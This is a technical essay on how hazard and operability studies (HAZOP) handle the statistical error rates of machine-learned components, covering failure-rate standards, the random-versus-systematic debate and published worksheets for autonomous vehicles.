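# Statistical error rates and discrete deviations in the hazard analysis of learned components

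## How a HAZOP works and what an error rate measures

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group of engineers and operators reviews a design piece by piece. They ask how each piece could depart from what its designer intended, and record the possible causes and consequences of each departure, along with any existing safeguards. The method came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. Engineers have since applied it to train protection, software and robots, and it has an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

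HAZOP teams now review some designs that contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of programming it explicitly. A driverless car, for example, uses a learned vision system to find pedestrians. A learned component gives wrong outputs on some share of the inputs it meets, even when its hardware and code have no faults. That share is its error rate. A HAZOP worksheet has columns for a deviation, its causes, its consequences and its safeguards, and it is not obvious which of these an error rate belongs in, if any.

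### From node to action

The team works from a drawing, which for a chemical plant is the piping and instrumentation diagram showing the lines, vessels, valves and instruments. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), which cover hazardous plants in the Australian state of New South Wales, describe a team of about five to eight people under a chairperson independent of the operator. They advise half-day sessions where possible, because the work becomes tedious.

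A US Department of Energy handbook (DOE, 2004) applies the steps to a small system that adds chlorine to cooling water to stop anything growing in it. A pump drives water round a loop and through a venturi, a narrowing in the pipe where the flow creates a vacuum. The vacuum draws chlorine gas into the water, which carries it to a basin.

The team first chooses a node, the section of the design that it will examine as one piece. The chlorination system can be treated as one node, two, or three (the chlorine supply, the loop and the basin). The team may miss deviations if the nodes are too large, but nodes that are too small slow the study and can put the root cause of a problem on a different sheet from its effects.

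Someone who knows the design then states the design intent for that node, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. For the loop, the intent is a steady flow of chlorinated water to the basin, with the pump at its nominal 30 gallons an hour.

Next the team combines a parameter of the node, such as flow or temperature, with a guideword. The standard has seven basic guidewords: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. It adds early, late, before and after for timing and sequence. "No" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", and "other than" with "location" gives "wrong location". Many pairs make no sense. *HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015) gives students a grid of combinations in which "more" with "reaction" yields a runaway reaction, but the cell for "reverse" with "temperature" is empty.

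For each remaining deviation, the team looks for causes. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* lists the usual kinds: hardware failures, human errors, an unexpected state of the process, and outside disruptions such as a power cut. The team then records the consequences as if active protection, such as relief valves, had failed, and lists that protection in the safeguards column. If the team finds the safeguards inadequate for the danger, it adds an action, usually a question for a named person to settle after the meeting. The NSW Department of Planning wants safeguards recorded even where the team asks for no action, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

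Two rows from DOE's worksheet for the chlorination loop show the result.

| Guideword and deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow in the chlorination loop | Pump failure; loss of electric power to the pump | No chlorine reaches the basin; chlorine concentration in the basin falls | Pump malfunction alarm |
| No flow in the chlorination loop | Low water level in the basin | Possible damage to the pump; no chlorine reaches the basin; chlorine concentration falls | Low-level alarm; water level indicator |

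The team asked for no action on either row. For low flow, high flow and backflow in the same loop, it entered "None identified" under causes and closed the rows. Beside high flow, it noted that the pump normally runs at full speed.

An action can lead to less equipment than the team first proposed. In an NSW Department of Planning worked example about a fictional kerosene refinery, the deviation is high pressure in a condenser, caused by a loss of cooling water. The team proposed a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and rerouted water lines. Detailed analysis after the meeting showed that the sensor and rerouting were adequate and that the backup supply was not justified.

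### What a worksheet row takes for granted

A HAZOP rests on the premise, stated by DOE, that processes work well under design conditions and that accidents and operating problems can occur when conditions depart from them. Two groups that have tried to extend the method to machine learning treat this as an assumption of the theory: Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, and Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The design intent is the baseline for everything on the HAZOP worksheet. IEC places verification of the design intent outside the study and asks only that the study leader make sure it is accurate enough for the study to proceed.

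A row also treats its deviation as something that either happens or does not. The flowchart in the New South Wales guidelines, for example, includes the question "Is MORE FLOW possible?", with one arrow for yes and one for no. This holds even for guidewords of quantity. A temperature can take any value, but it is either within the design range or outside it. The team also considers likelihood, mostly through experience and judgement, with a numerical analysis for the major risks. Even then, it is the likelihood of an event that is normally absent, such as a pump stopping after running for a long time.

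In a HAZOP, the team addresses the cause first, according to the NSW Department of Planning. A team using failure modes and effects analysis, a related method, instead starts from the failure of each piece of equipment and does not specifically ask why it failed. Under the University of Auckland's rule, a deviation in a HAZOP counts as meaningful once someone has found a credible cause for it. The consequence that matters for learned components is that the team treats "none identified" in the cause column as good news and moves on.

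Last, the team assumes that knowing the cause in a row tells them what to do. The New South Wales flowchart allows for changes that prevent the deviation, make it less likely or protect against its consequences, and the accompanying text refers to measures to eliminate the identified cause. A second power supply for the chlorination pump would largely remove one of its two listed causes, and anyone reading the sheet could see which row had improved and why.

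The method looks well suited in one respect to software, which cannot wear out. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, points out that a HAZOP considers deviations of a system's parameters, whereas other methods consider the failure modes of its parts. The team can therefore apply the guidewords without assuming that a part has broken. The difficulty comes in the next column of the worksheet, where the team has to say what caused the deviation.

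### Training, testing and three words for going wrong

A learned component begins as a program with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect examples, such as photographs of streets, and people label them with the right answer. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the program's outputs better match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Qi and colleagues, whose case study is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera, divide the work into data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings and deployment. To test the result, developers run it on labelled examples kept out of training and count the wrong answers.

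Dong and colleagues explain their method with a small example, a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in the unit square, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The task is to train a model that classifies the points, and then to state an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next one. If the points stood for traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be dangerous, while mistaking green for red would only hurt performance, so a safety analysis should count only the errors that affect safety.

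The term "wrong answer" needs care because engineers give fixed meanings to related words. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. For example, a wrong constant in a controller's program is a fault. It is dormant until the program uses it and computes a wrong valve position, which is an error. If the valve then moves to the wrong place, the controller has failed.

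In machine learning, any wrong output is loosely called an error, and "error rate" uses the word in this sense. In the stricter vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, a missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector. For the car as a whole it is an error, which may or may not lead to a failure of the car. The fault is harder to find. It might be a shortage of similar photographs or a batch of bad labels, but the immediate source is a large set of numbers that training adjusted together, and usually no single number is wrong by itself.

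Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for when a system's individual failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. By their definition, a dependable system may sometimes fail, as long as its failures stay within those limits.

### The error rate as an integral

An error rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the component gives a wrong output. The words about the distribution are easy to skip, and without them the number has no meaning. For safety the distribution that matters is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. Dong and colleagues call the resulting quantity the probability of misclassification per random input and write it as

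$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. The indicator $I(x)$ equals 1 if the component misclassifies the input $x$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile, a probability density over the inputs. The integral adds up the probability of every input the component misclassifies. If the inputs are discrete, the integral becomes a sum.

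Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a camera, because no list exists of all the images a street can produce. A tester can estimate it by drawing inputs at random from the profile and counting the errors. For example, 100 errors in 10,000 inputs give an estimate of 1%.

The formula has an ancestor in conventional safety engineering. An emergency shutdown system stands idle until something goes wrong, and engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not do its job when the plant needs it. For a program that either handles a demand $d$ correctly or fails on it, the calculation has the same shape:

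$$\mathrm{pfd} = \int_{\mathcal{D}} I(d)\,\mathrm{Op}(d)\,dd$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the set of possible demands and $I(d)$ equal to 1 for a demand on which the program fails. Dong and colleagues describe their measure as a natural extension of this one.

A worn valve may open today and stick tomorrow on the same demand. A trained classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness comes from which image arrives next. This is one reason engineers dispute whether its failures are random or systematic.

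Robustness is a different property, though people often mention the two together. A model is robust if its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless.

### A detector that misses 1% of frames

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car has a camera-based pedestrian detector that processes 10 frames a second. In 1% of the frames that contain a visible pedestrian, the detector does not report one. In the formula, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of frames with a visible pedestrian, $I(x)$ is 1 for a miss, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. False alarms, where the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, would need a separate rate.

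The error rate depends on both the detector and the conditions in which it operates. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of such frames by day and 3% after dark, and 80% of the frames come from daytime driving. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. If the same car, with the same software, moves to a route where half the frames come after dark, the rate rises to 1.75%.

A 1% miss rate per frame is also very different from a 1% probability of failure on demand, because the detector processes ten frames a second. A shutdown system with a 1% probability of failure on demand would fail about once a century if it faced one demand a year. While a pedestrian is in view, the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame every ten seconds on average, or 360 of the 36,000 frames in an hour.

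The error rate doesn't determine how those 360 misses are spread over time. They might be isolated, each followed a tenth of a second later by a correct detection, or they might come in nine unbroken runs of four seconds each. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds. Dong and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent, like tosses of the same weighted coin. This assumption is a poor fit for neighbouring frames from a moving camera, because they show almost the same scene.

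A HAZOP team could take the detector as a node and combine "no" with "detection". The team would answer yes to the flowchart's question of whether this deviation is possible, because it happens about six times a minute when a pedestrian is in view. The team would then look for causes such as a dead camera, a loose connector or a corrupted file, and each of these deserves a row. None of them explains the 1% miss rate, which occurs when the lens is clean, the cable is sound and the software is exactly what the developers approved. The team could accurately enter "None identified" as the cause of these misses, and on a chemical plant that entry would close the row.

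Rewording the design intent does not solve this problem. IEC expects a designer to ensure that a system will not fail under any foreseeable conditions, so the intent might be "report every visible pedestrian in every frame". The detector would then have been outside its intent since installation, with no event marking the departure. If the intent is instead "miss a visible pedestrian in no more than 1% of frames", the detector meets it, so the team has no deviation to record and the 360 misses an hour are part of normal operation.

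## Whether a model's errors are random or systematic failures

A learned component is software that behaves statistically, and safety engineers disagree about whether its errors are random or systematic failures. Random failures are those that engineers accept they can't trace to a cause in advance, so they assign them a rate. If a learned component's errors counted as random, a HAZOP team could record an error rate instead of looking for the cause of each error, such as a missed pedestrian. But most standards treat software failures as systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that someone should find and remove.

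### Why hardware gets a rate and software does not

In ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, a random hardware failure can occur unpredictably during a part's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. Relays fail this way because they vary slightly when they leave the factory and are then exposed to heat, vibration and load. Nobody knows when a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer can test thousands of them to estimate how many will stick per million hours. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* uses the term "random hardware failures" for the part of a product's life in which this rate is constant.

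ISO 26262 defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or another such factor. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Every copy of the program contains the fault, so replacing the computer does not fix it, and a backup computer running the same program will fail under the same conditions.

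Random and systematic failures are handled differently. For random failures, such as those of relays, an analyst with a failure rate for each part can combine the rates in a fault tree, compare the result with a limit and work out how much a second relay would help. For a systematic failure, the analyst normally has no number to put in the tree. The developers instead follow a process strict enough to make design mistakes unlikely, with reviews, tests and a record linking each requirement to the code that meets it.

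Civil aviation sets numerical failure limits for hardware but not for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that engineers give each dangerous condition of the aircraft a limit, such as one in a thousand flight hours for a condition with minor effects, and then divide that limit among the hardware. The software gets a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. Severe consequences require both a lower limit and a stricter level, but nobody calculates a failure probability for the software. Similarly, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), describes determining the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best".

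IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Daniels and Tudor (2022) list the limits for each level in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
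| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The limits per demand apply to functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly limits apply to functions in frequent or continuous use. Both cover a whole safety function, including its hardware, and IEC 61508 has no separate numerical limit for the software. But it recommends statistical testing of software, so it is less restrictive about the use of software failure rates than the aviation standard DO-178C, which does not allow them in a safety assessment.

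### Four answers for learned components

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that machine learning introduces kinds of fault that programmed software does not have, but no new kinds of failure. The new faults occur in the layout of the network, the learning algorithm and the training set. They argue that these faults can only increase the component's error rate, meaning that it produces an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software also take that form, so they conclude that the existing recommendations for failure analysis apply unchanged.

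This is right about the form of the failure, because a missed pedestrian is a wrong output whether a programmer or a training run produced the detector. But a fault can only increase an error rate that was already there. Salay and colleagues list an error rate among the normal characteristics of a learned model and write that such a component "will periodically fail". An analyst who traced failures back to faults could correct every bad label in the training set and still have to explain the errors of a well-trained model. Elsewhere in the paper, Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data will ever bring the error rate low enough for high-risk functions, and they want the design to tolerate errors, for example by comparing two pedestrian recognisers trained on different data.

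Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a learned component adds to a system's dangerous random failures and should count toward the limit on them. They compare training a neural network to fitting a straight line through points on a graph. The slope of the line depends on which points were sampled, and the parameters of a trained network likewise contain some statistical scatter, so some of its decisions will be wrong. IEC 61508 requires a predictable system, and in their view a learned component can be predictable only in the statistical sense. They call its contribution to random failures a key difference from normal systems, where engineers consider the software deterministic and expect only systematic errors from it.

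Khlaaf reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2023 report, released as a preprint in 2026. Failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis were developed for parts whose failure rates engineers had measured. Software failures come from the design and from what the designers intended the system to do. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does little to uncover the design problems behind the failures. The problem is worse for learned models because of their size, complexity and what Khlaaf describes as their non-deterministic behaviour.

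Khlaaf is more convincing on whether a failure rate helps to find what is wrong with a model than on whether anyone can measure one. Developers routinely measure error rates. But a 1% rate of missed pedestrians would be the same whether the training set had too few photographs taken at night or too few of people in wheelchairs. Khlaaf does use probability in the report, where an example about a language model that produces biased text puts the likelihood of the hazard between one in a thousand and one in ten. Khlaaf objects mainly to methods that look for the danger in unreliable parts.

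A working group of the French and Canadian research programme DEEL, with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies, concluded that models make both random and systematic errors (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). The group bases this on the statistical distinction between bias and variance. Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, such as fitting a straight line to points on a curve. Variance is error from sensitivity to the particular examples in the training set. The group considers software standards incomplete because they cover only systematic errors. If the standards also covered random errors, a model's specification would include its acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does.

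Variance across training sets is a doubtful basis for classifying a model's errors as random failures, because the randomness ends once the model is trained. A manufacturer that trains ten detectors on ten sets of photographs will get ten different detectors, but it then installs one of them in every car. That detector's errors are as fixed as any other design mistake. Every copy will miss the same pedestrian in the same image, whereas two relays seldom stick at the same moment.

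The DEEL group also suggests comparing the model's error rate with the system's acceptable risk, whichever label is used. If the error rate is far too high, stricter development will not help, and the system needs an independent way to filter out the model's errors. If the two are similar, the analyst has to count the model's errors together with ordinary engineering mistakes. If the error rate is far lower, the engineering mistakes matter more and the existing standards are enough.

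### The budget for dangerous failures

Braband and Schäbe use a very simple classifier to show what their proposal would involve. Each object belongs to one of two groups, "left" or "right", and the classifier decides which by measuring one number, $X$. Within each group, $X$ follows a normal distribution. The classifier answers "left" if $X$ is at or below a threshold $z$, and "right" otherwise.

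Suppose that calling a left object "right" is the dangerous mistake. If the left group has mean $m_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$, the probability of this mistake for a left object is

$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A higher threshold makes the dangerous mistake rarer, at the price of more right objects that the classifier calls "left".

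In practice the system has to estimate $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ from training examples, and the estimates may be too favourable. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence bound on the unfavourable side, so that the calculation uses a higher mean and a larger spread than the sample showed. If each true parameter has probability $\gamma$ of lying beyond its bound, the probability that at least one does is at most $2\gamma$. The allowance for the algorithm has to cover both its mistakes and this uncertainty, so it comes to $\alpha + 2\gamma$.

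A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's half again:

$$0.1 = \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{hardware}} + \underbrace{0.025}_{\alpha} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.0125}_{2\gamma}$$

The designer chooses the split. A designer with better hardware could leave more for the algorithm, and one with plenty of training data could make $\gamma$ smaller and allow a larger $\alpha$.

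An invented example shows how much uncertainty about the true mean and standard deviation raises the threshold. Suppose the training set has 100 left objects, with a sample mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those were the true values, a threshold of 1.96 would give an $\alpha$ of 0.025. With $\gamma$ at 0.0125, the bounds are about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation, and the threshold must rise to about 2.56. With 10,000 examples, the threshold would need to be only about 2.01.

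The same method is much less credible at SIL 4, where the whole function may fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. Dividing that limit in the same proportions leaves an $\alpha$ of 0.000025, or one dangerous mistake in 40,000. The threshold is then so far into the tail of the bell curve that the training set may contain no examples near it, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that a practical application would have to justify this assumption, and they call the example academic. For camera images, there is no comparable formula to start from.

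The sum also combines two kinds of probability. The first term, $\alpha$, is a frequency: over many demands, the classifier will get that share of left objects wrong. But $\gamma$ measures doubt about a fixed quantity. According to the paper, it needs a Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability can express uncertainty about something that does not vary. If the true mean lies beyond its bound, it lies there on every demand and in every copy of the classifier, as a systematic fault would. Half of the algorithm's share of the random budget therefore covers the possibility of a systematic fault.

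### Randomness that comes from the inputs

Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, calls the distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). The word "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it again until someone corrects the fault. But users see failures spread out over time, and they do not know when the next troublesome input will arrive. Littlewood concludes that probabilities are needed to describe software failures for the same reason that they are needed for hardware.

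Critics have resisted treating software failures as random for decades. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, one critic objected that the environment is random but the software is not. Littlewood agreed, but replied that if a program's faults are triggered at random, its failures are random too.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates an assessor's uncertainty about which inputs will make the program fail from uncertainty about which inputs will arrive. In the integral for the probability of failure on demand, the first corresponds to the indicator $I(d)$ and the second to the operational profile $\mathrm{Op}(d)$.

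The argument creates a difficulty for Braband and Schäbe, because they had made it themselves five years earlier. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, consider an ordinary deterministic program with many faults. If use of the program triggers fault number $i$ once every $a_i$ hours on average, the failures from all the faults together come close to a Poisson process with the rate

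$$\lambda = \sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Engineers commonly model random hardware failures as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate.

The sum shows why the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

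Schäbe and Braband illustrate their model with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The fault had been in the program from the start and would have produced the same failure whenever anyone repeated the sequence. The failures looked random to an outsider, and Schäbe and Braband conclude that a failure rate, possibly one that changes over time, could describe them.

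By Braband and Schäbe's own earlier reasoning, the inputs give ordinary software a failure rate too, so they were wrong in 2020 to treat "random behavior of the software itself" as peculiar to artificial intelligence. A learned component differs mainly in the size of that rate. Developers of conventional safety software expect a strict process to make the rate negligible and leave it out when they add up failure rates, but an error rate of 1% is too large to omit.

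The 2015 model suits conventional software better than a pedestrian detector. It requires that failures are rare, that different faults act independently, and that the pattern of use stays the same. The detector that misses 1% of frames does not meet these conditions, since its misses are frequent, tend to cluster, and increase after dark. An analyst who put its error rate into a Poisson model would miscalculate the chance of a long run of misses.

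Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for conventional software, mainly because a program's probability of success is not the same on every run. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times, which would give a tester great confidence, and is then certain to fail on the next run. Another example is a program that cannot handle 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day.

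The leap-year example applies to a typical image classifier, but the counter example does not, because such a classifier keeps no memory of earlier images. A team could test a detector on the road from March to October and obtain an accurate error rate that would not predict its performance in the first snowfall. On this point the two sides are closer than they seem. Littlewood writes that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that testing in one environment cannot predict reliability in another. Schäbe and Braband, as well as Daniels and Tudor, cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, whose control software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways than Ariane 4, and the software crashed on a value that Ariane 4 had never produced.

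### What a rate does not settle

Littlewood's argument reconciles much of the disagreement. An engineer can accept that every error a trained classifier makes is systematic in its mechanism and still give the classifier an error rate, if the rate comes with an operational profile. This is compatible with Salay and colleagues' view that the failures are ordinary wrong outputs. It also supports Braband and Schäbe's demand for room in the budget, but not their reason for it. It does not answer Khlaaf's complaint that a rate hides the design problem.

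Recent technical work has mostly described these errors with probabilities. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, call the mistakes of learned models "a new class of failure" and include them in a probabilistic model of a group of self-driving vehicles. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) covers failure probabilities and rates for perception components, and the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

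Pai's paper is the clearest attempt to apply both labels, random and systematic, to the same model. It concerns a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network examines 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Pai describes the network as deterministic and systematic, but models its failures as random. The fault tree includes a probability of failing to detect the sign, alongside random hardware failures. It omits logic errors in the conventional software, as is standard practice. Pai acknowledges that including the network departs from convention, and justifies it by arguing that the inputs follow a probability distribution.

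The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 0.02% of taxi operations. Pai derives from this a requirement that the network miss the sign in no more than 10% of individual images. If misses were independent between images, seven or more misses out of 12 would occur with a probability of about 0.005%, which is within the limit. But the images show the same sign moments apart, so the misses may be correlated. In the extreme case, where the network either sees the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, the system fails in 10% of operations, which is 500 times the limit.

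Pai recognises that the images are not independent, and argues that the calculation is acceptable for setting requirements but that engineers must not use it to verify that the finished system meets them. They have to test with realistic sequences of images and check the failure rates of both the network and the whole warning function. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, since a network could satisfy the 10% requirement and still leave the system far outside its limit. Classifying the network's errors as random justifies giving it a failure probability, but not treating 12 images as independent in the way 12 separate relays might be.

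A service built on a language model often generates text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Such an error does not fit the usual description of a systematic failure, because repeating the circumstances does not guarantee that it will recur. Earlier answers in a conversation also affect later questions, which raises the same problem as Daniels and Tudor's counter.

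Zhao argues that reliability still means the same thing for these models but has to refer to particular users. In an evaluation Zhao cites, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 80% like the first set and 20% like the second would get wrong answers to about 16% of them. With the proportions reversed, the user would get wrong answers to about 38%.

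## Writing an error rate into the deviation column

A HAZOP team that accepts that a learned component has an error rate still has to decide where to record it on the worksheet. Published worksheets for learned components mostly put the errors outside the deviation column, even though a high error rate is a departure from what the designer wanted and so seems to belong there. Some list the errors as a hazard or as the cause of a deviation further along, and some restate the rate as a minimum reliability and list it among the mitigations.

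### A wrong value on its way to the path planner

Dong and colleagues carried out a HAZOP on an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and wind farm cables and then docks itself. A learned detector finds objects in the camera images, and the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path relies on its results. The study used a simulated vehicle in a simulated tank with six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

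They started from the properties of a successful mission. The vehicle must miss no key asset, collide with nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely. One of their nodes was the flow of data from the detector to obstacle avoidance and path planning. For the deviation "wrong value", they gave misclassification as the cause. The consequences included erratic navigation and a collision with an asset. The mitigations were a separate acoustic guidance system, a rule that the vehicle keeps its maximum safe distance when it is uncertain, and a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects.

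This choice of node avoids an empty cause column. A team that examines the detector by itself has trouble saying why it misses a pedestrian, but a team that examines the data leaving the detector can write "misclassification". DOE's team did something similar when it gave "pump failure" as a cause of no flow in the chlorination loop. But pumps normally work, whereas a classifier may be wrong once a year or several times a minute, and the entry "misclassification" doesn't show how often.

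### The three levels of HILLS

Qi and colleagues wanted a HAZOP that would also examine how developers made the model. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and applies guidewords to each separately.

The system level works much like an ordinary HAZOP. Its nodes are the user, the hardware and data transmission, and a typical deviation is "no action", where the vehicle drifts in the current because the sensor has sent nothing. Misclassification also appears at this level as a possible cause of a crash, but some remedies depend on how the developers trained the model, and the system level has no node for training.

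At the lifecycle level, the nodes are mostly steps in development, such as data collection and labelling. At the inner level, each node is a layer of the network or, if the network has more than five layers, a block of layers that the analyst has grouped together. A hazard at either level is a "latent hazard", because it cannot lead to an accident directly.

Qi and colleagues redefine three of the standard guidewords. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guidewords: wrong, invalid, incomplete, incapable (for data that people cannot label) and perturbed (for data that an attacker has altered). None of these guidewords refers to how often the model is wrong. In the published rows, low accuracy appears in a different column, although a team could have combined "less" with "accuracy".

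| Study and node | Deviation | Cause | Hazard or consequence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: data from detector to path planner | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance; collision; failed inspection | Acoustic guidance; minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; safe distance if uncertain |
| Qi and colleagues: labelling | Wrong label | Mistake by the person labelling | Low prediction accuracy | Classifier accuracy or reliability above X for critical objects; check of the labels |
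| Qi and colleagues: feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Too few layers | Wrong outputs | Deeper layers |

The labelling row fits the HAZOP format well. A wrong label is a definite event with a human cause, and someone can look for it and correct it. But one wrong label among 10,000 would have no measurable effect on accuracy. To get from the deviation to the hazard, the team would need to know what share of the labels is wrong and to say what accuracy counts as low. The row contains neither figure, and X has no value.

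Qi and colleagues leave open how to connect the three levels. They suggest treating a shared guideword as a clue, so a team that finds "no action" at one level and "no localisation" at another should ask whether the two are related. They concede that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that this approach works only in the ideal case where the words match. They also sketch a Bayesian network with illustrative probabilities, but call its practical use an open challenge.

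The missing connection matters especially for error rates. The same weakness of the detector appears as "misclassification" at the system level, "low prediction accuracy" at the lifecycle level, and "wrong outputs" at the inner level. Misclassification is a single event and low accuracy is a rate, but HILLS has no rule for working out how many misclassifications a given accuracy implies for the vehicle, or how many of those would matter.

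### Worksheets from 2025 and 2026

More recent worksheets have new guidewords but still no thresholds. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) presents a conceptual worksheet for a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers works for the science division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but the presentation does not set out HSE policy. Under the guideword "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space, which is one wrong output. Under "bias amplification", it detects some kinds of object poorly, such as dark ones, which is a high error rate for a group of inputs. Other rows cover overconfidence and performance that declines over time.

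These entries are all in one deviation column, but a team would need different evidence for each. A single film clip could show that the vehicle mistook a floor for open space. To show that the vehicle is worse at detecting dark objects, the team would have to test it on many dark and light objects and decide how large a difference matters.

Chambers also applies failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to the same vehicle, and that method has a column for frequency. The failure "contextual misinterpretation" scores 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 315. The occurrence score is a judgement, not a measured rate. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems that follows the flow of information between components. Its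 standard table has columns for the guideword, deviation, causes, effects, detection and protection, and recommendations, but none for how often the deviation happens.

### Guidewords for the scene and the camera

A different approach is to look for deviations in what the camera sees. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues apply guidewords to computer vision in general. In their model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm then processes the camera's data. They divide this path into seven locations, one of which is the algorithm. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information, and they record it at the location where it first occurs.

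The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, which give 884 combinations with the 17 guidewords. For example, "no" with "texture" gives an object that looks uniform, such as a blank wall, and "more" with the intensity of a light source gives overexposure. At least three co-authors worked through each location. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, puts the checklist at more than 1,000 entries.

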